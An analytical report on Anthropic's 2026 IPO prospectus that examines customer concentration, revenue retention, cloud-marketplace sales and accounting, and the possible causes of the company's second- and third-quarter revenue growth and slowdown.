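In the twelve months to September 30, more than 11,900 customers each generated at least $100,000 in revenue. Rijo, citing the amended S-1, reports that more than 1,900 of these generated over $1 million each and about 250 generated over $10 million. Sacra reports that the 11,900 accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue for the period, and that about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. The larger customers averaged about $2.2 million each, and the smaller ones about $230, slightly less than a year of Claude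 Pro at $20 a month. Both averages are calculated from Sacra's figures.

Spending is uneven among the large customers too. The five biggest paid about $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the other 245 or so above $10 million paid at least $2.5 billion over the year. Together that makes at least $10.8 billion, or 30% of the year's revenue. The true share is probably nearer half. If customers between $100,000 and $1 million averaged $300,000, and those between $1 million and $10 million averaged $3 million, they paid about $8 billion in total, which leaves $18 billion for the top 250. (The two averages are assumptions.)

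The number of million-dollar customers grew fastest before the second quarter began. It rose from 500 in February to more than 1,000 by April 6, then took almost six months to reach 1,900. The slowdown may partly reflect how Anthropic counts these customers. The September figure uses a full year's revenue, so it would exclude a company that began paying $100,000 a month in March and had paid only $700,000 by the end of September. If the April figure instead used each customer's current rate of spending, the same company would have counted immediately.

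A customer count is also a poor measure of revenue. Five hundred new customers each paying exactly $1 million a year would add $125 million a quarter, under 2% of the second quarter's $6.8 billion increase. The doubling in customers explains much of that increase only if many of them spent far more than $1 million a year.

*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. That is about 250 companies, or 2% of the 11,900 large customers. This group presumably overlaps with the 250 customers that pay more than $10 million, but the two are not the same. In the third quarter, the Fortune 500 customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. A company with expenses of $20 billion a year would have paid at most about $5 million that quarter. The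 other 98% of large customers are smaller American firms, foreign companies and other organisations.

Reports on the filing contain far less detail about customers' industries and countries than about their size. Sacra's named customers include the consulting firms Deloitte and PwC. PwC has reported using Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Such examples show that companies outside the software industry buy Claude for their own work, but not how much they spend.

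### The five largest customers

The table shows how much of Anthropic's revenue came from its biggest customers. The dollar amounts are calculated. The first-half row is the nine-month figure minus the third-quarter figure, assuming the same five customers were the biggest in both periods.

| Period | Largest customers | Share of revenue | Revenue from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Top two | 24% | $1.1 billion |
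| January–September 2026 | Top five | about 25% | $8.3 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Top five | 21% | $3.6 billion |
| January–June 2026 | Top five | about 29% (calculated) | $4.7 billion |

The top five customers paid an average of about $1.7 billion each over the nine months, three times what either of the two largest customers paid in all of 2025. But no single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, whereas each of the top two had accounted for 12% the year before. Anthropic expects to keep earning "a significant portion of our revenue from a limited number of customers" (quoted in McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). In *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) judges that this concentration is not a major issue.

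Anthropic has not named its largest customers. QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), a Chinese report on the draft prospectus, says some investors thought the two largest in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but stresses that this is a guess. The amounts are consistent with it. According to press reports in the summer of 2025, the top two customers were paying $1.2 billion a year, and 24% of that year's revenue is $1.1 billion.

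Even estimates are scarce for 2026. Sacra estimates that Cursor was earning $2 billion a year early in 2026, or $1.5 billion over nine months. It could have paid Anthropic the average of $1.7 billion only if its own sales had grown quickly, but it could still be one of the five if another customer paid enough to raise the average. Reselling Claude cannot by itself put Amazon and Google on the list. They handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, so if Anthropic counted a marketplace as a customer, its top two customers would have had about twice the share it reported.

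In May, a consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had spent half a billion dollars in one month. Anthropic's five largest customers averaged about $185 million a month each, so this client would have spent nearly three times that average. That is possible for one month of uncontrolled use, but it makes the story harder to believe.

Most of the increase probably came from customers outside the five largest. If the top five had the same 29% share of revenue in both the first quarter and the second, they added about $2 billion of the $6.8 billion increase, and everyone else added $4.8 billion. Their share could have changed, but for them to supply even half of the increase, it would have had to rise from about 14% to 35%. The anonymous *Private Company Research Note* listed "one or more mega-enterprise deals" as a likely reason for the rise in Anthropic's run rate from $19 billion to $30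 billion in the spring. But a customer at the 10% ceiling would have paid at an average rate of $4.4 billion a year from January to September, so a single deal is unlikely to have added the whole $11 billion.

### Old customers and new ones

The growth could have come from existing customers or new ones. Net revenue retention compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then. Suppose three companies paid Anthropic $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000 last year, or $100,000 in total. This year the first has left, the second pays $300,000 and the third pays $600,000. The total is now $900,000, so retention is 900% despite the lost customer. A fourth company that signed up in January and pays $2 million is not counted, because it paid nothing last year.

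Anthropic reported retention of about 900% as of September 30, 2026. In June, before the S-1 was public, PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. The difference matters a good deal for the cause of the growth. Anthropic's revenue was $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $16.956 billion a year later. At PitchBook's estimates, the older customers would have supplied at most 14% of the later figure, and nearly all the growth would have come from new ones. At 900%, the older customers supplied $12.4 billion, or 73%. (This calculation assumes that Anthropic compares one quarter with the same quarter a year earlier and includes every customer. If it includes only some of them, the 73% is too high.)

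Lorica notes that customers reached 900% from small starting points. Anthropic (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers and that its run rate had passed $5 billion in August. Even if businesses had supplied all of that revenue, each would have paid about $17,000 a year on average. A company can multiply a bill of that size by nine only once, when it moves from a trial in one team to general use.

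The measure is also an average weighted by dollars, so it does not describe a typical customer. If 99 customers pay $1,000 in both years and one customer's bill rises from $1,000 to $801,000, retention is again 900%. Given how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from its top 250 customers, a few of them probably had a large effect on the figure.

The twelve-month window is a bigger problem for the second quarter. A company that signed up in December 2025 and tripled its use in May counts as new in September's figure, although it was already a customer when the quarter began. Companies already paying in March therefore probably accounted for more than 73% of second-quarter revenue. How much of their ninefold increase came between March and June is unknown.

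More large customers also now buy more than one kind of product. In the S-1, Anthropic reports that over half of the customers above $100,000 use both the Claude Platform and a first-party app, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. There are 11,900 customers above that threshold, so over half is about 6,000 organisations. First-party apps are products that Anthropic sells under its own name, such as Claude Code and Cowork.

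A bank might give Claude Code to its developers and then build an agent on the Claude Platform to answer customers' questions. The agent would bring in money from a department that had paid nothing before, and it would use tokens whether or not any employee was at work. That would support the agent explanation. But a software company that uses Claude Code and builds its own code-review tool on the platform also counts as using two products, and all of its spending is on coding. Some of the rise may also reflect which companies crossed the $100,000 line during the year, since a company that uses two products is more likely to spend that much.

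### Sales through the cloud marketplaces

Amazon sells Claude to its cloud customers through a service called Bedrock (Fortune, 2026). A company that already has a contract with Amazon can add Claude without approving a new supplier, which makes it easier to start quickly.

Marketplaces supplied 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). McEachran gives 48% for January to September, but Lorica and Fried also give that figure for the first half. The share had hardly changed since 2025, when Amazon and Google alone supplied 47%.

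The table combines the marketplace share with the S-1's split between usage-based sales and subscriptions. It assumes that all marketplace customers paid by usage. All dollar amounts are rounded or calculated.

| How customers bought, January–June 2026 | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through a cloud marketplace | $7.8 billion | 48% |
| Directly from Anthropic, paying by usage | $5.3 billion | 32% |
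| Directly from Anthropic, by subscription | $3.2 billion | 20% |

Anthropic counts the full price of marketplace sales as revenue (gross reporting), while OpenAI subtracts the cloud company's cut (net reporting). On a $100 sale of which Amazon keeps $16, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI would report $84, though the profit is the same either way. Under accounting rules, a seller reports gross if it controls the service before the customer receives it, which makes it the principal, and net if it is an agent arranging the sale for someone else. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected the securities regulator and large investors to examine Anthropic's use of gross reporting closely.

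The choice of method can't have caused the jump. If marketplaces supplied 48% of sales in each quarter and kept 16% of those sales, the 2025 average, net revenue still rose 144%, from $4.37 billion to $10.67 billion.

Growth would change only if the marketplaces' share had shifted between the quarters, and even then not by much. Even in the unrealistic case that all $7.8 billion of marketplace sales fell in the second quarter and none in the first, net revenue would still have risen by 118%.

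The *Private Company Research Note* also suggested that gross reporting helped lift the run rate from $19 billion to $30 billion. This could be true only if Anthropic switched from net to gross reporting between the two announcements, and there is no sign that it did. A switch would have added about $2.3 billion, a fifth of the rise (calculated).

Marketplaces also accounted for 58% of receivables, the money that customers still owed Anthropic, Lorica reports. That is ten percentage points more than their share of revenue. The cloud companies may pay later than customers who give Anthropic a credit card. Marketplace sales may also have grown fastest towards the end of June, so more of that money had not yet arrived.

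Rijo points out that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's investors and computing suppliers as well as its resellers. Anthropic pays some of the money they invest back to them for computing. But the marketplace revenue comes from the companies that buy Claude through Amazon or Google.

### Businesses and individual subscribers

Businesses provide 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to a commonly cited figure. PitchBook used that figure in June, Futurum Group gave about the same, and InterCapital put the share at roughly 85%. All three published before the S-1 was available, so none of these figures is based on filed accounts.

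The S-1 also includes an 80% figure, which is the share of revenue that came from usage-based charges in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) attributes all of that revenue to enterprise customers and contrasts it with individual subscriptions. But payment type doesn't cleanly separate businesses from individuals, since a hobbyist who builds an app on the Claude Platform pays by the token and a company that buys Team seats for its staff pays a subscription.

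Customer size is a more reliable guide to how much of the revenue came from businesses. Hardly any individual spends $100,000 a year on Claude, so the 74% of revenue from customers above that line came almost entirely from organisations. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers. Some of these are small firms, but Anthropic had only about 300,000 business customers a year earlier, so the great majority must be individuals. Businesses therefore supplied at least about 74% of revenue, and small firms could plausibly bring that to 80% or 85%.

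Consumers can account for only a modest part of the increase. If subscriptions made up 20% of revenue in both quarters, they added about $1.4 billion of the $6.8 billion, and some of that came from companies that bought seats.

Business customers bring in a lot of revenue but have made limited commitments to keep spending. Futurum Group read the high share of enterprise customers as a sign of pricing power and "genuine stickiness". Kahn, however, found that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. As of June 30, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion in future revenue, less than Anthropic took in during the second quarter alone. To get firmer commitments, Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to companies that sign for several years and accept a minimum payment.

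### Customers who broke Anthropic's rules

Between 5% and 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom Anthropic identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of $33.242 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion (calculated).

Anthropic has not published a breakdown of the violations. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this revenue to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A competitor can copy some of Claude's abilities this way for far less than developing them would cost, and Anthropic earns money from every question until it closes the account.

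The range in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) covers revenue from the customers Anthropic caught, some of whom may also have used Claude legitimately, and leaves out any it has not caught. The article stresses that the range is not a forecast of lost sales.

If the share was the same in every quarter, these customers supplied $340 million to $480 million of the second quarter's increase. That is a small part of the increase, but it doesn't fit any of the three main explanations well. Someone who distils Claude collects a large set of its answers to use as training data, so their bill depends on how much data they need. They may ask mostly about programming, and their spending would then look like demand for coding even though no one was using the code.

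### What the customer figures favour

Of the possible main causes of the growth, changes in billing fit the customer data least well. Anthropic's new Enterprise terms and its limits on Pro and Max plans applied to people who bought from Anthropic directly. If those changes had produced much of the growth, direct sales should have grown faster than marketplace sales. But the marketplaces kept their share, at 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Only the newer figure includes Microsoft, so the share sold through Amazon and Google may have fallen slightly. Even so, customers who never saw the new seat prices evidently increased their spending about as fast as those who did. Opus 4.7's higher token counts could still have contributed, because they could raise bills for both direct and marketplace customers.

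The number of million-dollar customers had doubled by April 6, which means many of the companies that contributed to second-quarter revenue were already spending heavily when the quarter began.

The remaining evidence suggests that the growth came from organisations that already used Claude and began using far more of it. Both the coding and the agent explanations predict this, so customer totals alone cannot distinguish between them. People who code with Claude spend much more than those who don't, which makes developers the more likely source of most of the increase. The growth in customers using two products is modest evidence that other work also grew.

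## What the third quarter shows about the causes

The explanations for the second quarter's jump lead to different predictions about the third quarter. If coding and longer agent tasks met a lasting need, customers should have kept increasing their use of Claude. If new computers mainly let Anthropic serve demand that had built up in the spring, growth should have slowed once that demand was met. If companies were spending experimental budgets, they should have cut them when the bills arrived.

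Revenue rose by $5.4 billion to $16.956 billion, an increase of 47% after 144% the quarter before. (The $16.8 billion reported by Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, is an earlier figure, which Anthropic gave potential investors almost three weeks before it filed the exact result.)

Anthropic attributes the growth to higher usage. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts" reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have risen by $6.0 billion, or 52% (calculated).

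### A smaller percentage of a larger number

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, from $4.7 billion the quarter before, and 47% in the third, from $11.6 billion. If Anthropic had added $6.8 billion again in the third quarter, its growth rate would still have dropped to 59%. The larger base therefore explains about 85 of the 97 percentage points by which growth slowed. To grow 144% again, Anthropic would have needed third-quarter revenue of $28.2 billion.

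Nothing in the quarterly totals suggests that demand fell. The dollar increase in revenue was $1.4 billion, or 21%, smaller in the third quarter than in the second, but changes in price could account for much of that difference. Price cuts and discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by $0.6 billion. The second-quarter increase may have been up to about $0.6 billion larger because Opus 4.7 counted the same text as more tokens. Without these two effects, heavier use added roughly $6.2 billion in the second quarter and $6.0 billion in the third. The Opus 4.7 estimate is rough, so the true gap between the quarters could be wider.

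### Growth inside the quarter

Growth looks weaker when measured by month. In *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) converted July's $65 billion run rate to about $5.4 billion for the month, subtracted that from a quarterly total of $16.8 billion, and concluded that revenue had barely grown in August and September. The filed total was slightly higher and leaves an average of $5.8 billion for each of those two months, 6% or 7% more than in July. If revenue rose in equal steps, it grew by about 4% a month, whereas the run rate had been growing by 8% a week in April and early May.

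Anthropic's second amendment to its S-1, filed on November 10, reported a revenue run rate of about $81 billion as of October 31. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calculated that the run rate had been about $71 billion a month earlier. That agrees with the equal-steps estimate of $5.9 billion for September, or $71 billion a year.

| Date in 2026 | Run rate | Average rise per week since the previous figure (calculated) | Weekly growth (calculated) |
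|---|---|---|---|
| End of July | over $65 billion | $1.6 billion | 3% |
| September 30 | about $71 billion | $0.7 billion | 1% |
| October 31 | about $81 billion | $2.3 billion | 3% |

Some of the third quarter's growth also came from sales increases during the second. A straight line between the May and July run rates gives a rate of about $58 billion at the end of June. If sales had stayed at that rate, third-quarter revenue would have been $14.4 billion, which accounts for just over half of the increase from the second quarter. By this method, growth after July 1 added about $2.5 billion to third-quarter revenue, while growth after April 1 had added $4.1 billion to second-quarter revenue. Growth therefore did slow, mostly in August and September.

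### OpenAI's recovery

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

OpenAI's sales support part of this. Its run rate had risen 35% since the start of July, to more than $40 billion, after a sluggish first half, according to Financial Times figures that Willison collected in August. The newspaper linked the recovery to GPT-5.6, a model OpenAI released in July. Anthropic's run rate rose by less than 25% over the whole quarter (calculated from the June estimate). Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, said that past trends had pointed to Anthropic dominating the market, until OpenAI's new model proved strong and Anthropic's disappointing (金融界, *Anthropic旗舰AI模型遇冷，低成本竞品大行其道*, 2026, a Chinese version of the Financial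 Times report).

OpenAI's figures are uncertain. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, reports that in October the Financial Times cut its estimate of OpenAI's run rate from about $68 billion to $50 billion, citing a miscalculation. The lower estimate is still well above August's, so OpenAI probably grew quickly. But its growth doesn't show how much business it took from Anthropic, because customers can pay for both and the market was expanding.

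The complaint about model quality also fits poorly with the release dates. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May, and its revenue more than doubled that quarter. Even if customers disliked these models, they bought a lot of them. In July, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of spending on Claude in Ramp's data, more than three times as much as any other model. A poor reception could still have reduced Anthropic's sales later, once OpenAI offered customers a strong alternative.

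### The best model and the cheaper ones

Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, came out in June. The US government soon forced the company to withdraw it on national security grounds, then let it return on July 1. By late August, Fable had not exceeded about 11% of what 70,000 businesses spent on Anthropic's tools, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times story. Analysts and investors said this was mainly because Fable was expensive and older models could handle most business work. Miles Clements, a partner at the venture capital firm Accel, which has invested nearly $1 billion in Anthropic, said that most people don't need the most advanced models.

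Much of the switching the story describes was from one Claude model to another. 金融界 reports that Opus 5, which is smaller and cheaper than Fable, came out on July 24 and overtook it in business spending within a month. A company that picks Opus over Fable pays Anthropic less for each job but remains a customer. The weak demand for Fable shows that Anthropic couldn't count on each new top model to raise customers' bills, which is a different problem from falling use.

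The withdrawal also makes the two quarters harder to compare. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June and then recovered, according to 金融界. Lost June sales would have made the second quarter slightly smaller and the third quarter's growth rate slightly higher, so the underlying slowdown may have been a little worse than the filed figures show. Kharazian also said that government data-retention rules deterred some customers from using Fable even after its return.

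Models from other companies are a more direct threat. Blodget writes that companies are using cheaper Chinese models for some of their work, and says usage data supports this. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, says that strong low-cost models and models that do specialised jobs with fewer tokens push spending down. He expected both to threaten revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, adds Google, whose Gemini 4 Carbon outperforms Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. But Google released that model on October 28, four weeks after the quarter ended.

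None of these writers measures how much Anthropic lost to cheaper rivals. The closest figure is the $600 million of price cuts and discounts, about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue, since competition is a common reason to lower prices. It leaves out customers who moved work elsewhere despite the discounts, and it includes reductions Anthropic might have made without any pressure.

### Customers who watched their bills

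金融界 reports that companies had begun to resist the size of their AI bills by June and were trying to use models more efficiently by August. How they saved matters for explaining the jump. A company's token use falls if it decides its experiment has failed and stops sending work to Claude. But if it moves to a cheaper model or negotiates a discount to get the same work for less money, its token use can keep rising while its bill stays level.

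Ramp's spending data fits the second pattern better. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026) contains two AI-generated summaries of a TechCrunch article. According to both, business spending on AI grew only 1.5% in late summer while the number of tokens kept climbing, and both cite price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. The summaries are weak evidence on their own, but they match Anthropic's statement that usage rose and prices fell.

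Companies weren't abandoning AI altogether, either. More than half of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for an AI product in September, and the share had risen steadily, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But this share only counts businesses, so a few heavy spenders could still have made large cuts.

Anthropic's five largest customers may be an example. Their share of revenue fell to 21% in the third quarter. If it was about 29% in the second quarter, as it was over the first half, they added only about $0.2 billion of the $5.4 billion increase. Their spending would then have levelled off, and other customers would have supplied nearly all the growth. In August, Anthropic told investors that 6,000 customers spent at least $100,000 a year. In its filing, it reported more than 11,900 by the end of September, although the two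 counts may use different dates or definitions.

### When the same task costs less

Improvements to Anthropic's models can reduce what customers pay. Rijo reports that, according to the S-1, Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. This lowers revenue per task but can increase the number of tasks, because some work that was too expensive before becomes worth handing over.

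Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a month at $1 each. After a 40% cut, the same tasks cost $600. To bring the bill back to $1,000, the company has to run 1,000 ÷ 0.6, or about 1,667 tasks, which is 67% more. The required increase is larger than the cut because every additional task also comes at the lower price. In general, if the cost per task falls by a fraction *c*, use has to rise by

1/(1 − *c*) − 1

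to keep revenue level. The answer changes quickly with *c*. A cut of 35% requires 54% more use, and a cut of 45% requires 82% more.

Few customers move all their work to a new model at once. The table shows how much extra use Anthropic would need if a customer moved only part of its spending from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. All the figures are calculated.

| Share of spending moved | Fall in the bill if use stays the same | Extra use needed to restore the bill |
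|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% | 67% |

A customer saves money as soon as it switches, but it needs time to find and set up new uses. If it ran 10% more tasks each month after a full switch, its bill would take between five and six months to return to its old level. Revenue can therefore fall for a while even if cheaper work eventually brings in more money.

Lorica argues that demand for software grows more readily than demand for office work. If so, falling costs should help revenue from coding more than revenue from much other agent work.

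Opus 5.5 can't explain much of the summer slowdown, because it came after Opus 5, which customers could use only from July 24. The $600 million in price reductions also suggests that its effect was small. If usage-based sales kept their first-half share of 80% of revenue, they came to about $13.6 billion in the third quarter, and a 40% saving across all of them would have cost Anthropic around $9 billion. However, the $600 million might miss part of any saving. If a model finishes a task with fewer tokens at the same price per token, the customer pays less, but Anthropic could reasonably record this as lower usage instead of a price reduction.

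### Summer holidays and the October rebound

August is a slow month for many businesses, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that the season hurts AI use in the third quarter. Ehsan notes a warning in the filing that holidays can affect the run rate. Blodget doubts that seasonality explains everything. He thinks it is early for such a product to have so sharp a summer dip, and he would have expected growth to speed up again in September.

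There is some direct evidence that AI use depends on people being at work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026), a short note, found that businesses' token use follows the same weekly pattern as their other card spending. Token use is steady from Monday to Friday and drops sharply at weekends, and weekend use is not rising over time. If people give Claude most of its work while they are at their desks, they will give it less when they go on holiday.

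The rebound in October fits this reading. Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in a month, and the weekly increase of $2.3 billion was slightly larger than in March. These figures slightly overstate October's growth because a 28-day window ending on September 30 includes Labor Day, a US public holiday, so one of its 20 weekdays was unusually quiet. That could account for a few of the 14 percentage points. According to the filing, run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

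Customers returning from holidays may explain the pickup in October, but so may Opus 5.5 or lower prices. Mowshowitz had expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter after a weak period for Anthropic's models. Total revenue alone can't distinguish the effect of a better model from that of customers returning from holidays.

Ramp's figures for October are much weaker. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that business spending on AI reached a new peak but rose only 1.65% from September. Spending also rose among the top 1% of spenders. Anthropic may have grown faster than this because it took customers from its rivals that month. The gap may also arise because Ramp's data leaves out foreign customers and records Claude bought through Amazon as a payment to Amazon.

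Even if sales stayed at October's level in November and December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20.3 billion, $3.3 billion (19%) more than in the third quarter (calculated).

### What the quarter rules out

Overspending and short trials cannot have caused most of the second quarter's jump, because customers increased their spending in the third quarter. Even a six-month trial that began in March would have ended by October, when the run rate was still climbing.

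The third quarter also rules out higher prices as the main cause. Opus 4.7 and the new Enterprise terms may have raised some bills in the spring, but Anthropic's revenue grew by another $5.4 billion in the third quarter, even though price cuts and discounts made that increase smaller.

The capacity explanation predicted a slowdown, and growth did weaken after the new machines should have arrived. Yet Anthropic was still short of computers. It rented $5.0 billion of short-term compute during the quarter, which was the main reason for its $567 million operating loss. Deutscher attributes the rentals to higher demand than the company had expected, though some of the machines may have trained new models instead of serving customers. Blodget allows that the shortage may have held back revenue in the summer, but a company that has to turn customers away has little reason to offer discounts, as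 Anthropic did. A one-off backlog from the spring doesn't explain the October rebound either.

Stevens's weekly pattern is evidence against the strongest form of the agent explanation, in which Claude works around the clock without people. It is still consistent with longer tasks in general, since a developer can give Claude long jobs from Monday to Friday and stop on Saturday.

The third quarter doesn't settle whether coding or other agent work drove the second-quarter growth, because revenue would be expected to keep growing in either case. It also doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from cheaper tasks and how much from weaker demand. To separate the two, Anthropic would have to publish the number of tasks customers ran each month and what they paid for each. If the number of tasks kept rising at its spring pace through August while the price of each fell, demand held up and the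 slowdown came from cheaper tasks. If the number of tasks also stalled, the holidays or competition from OpenAI played a larger part.
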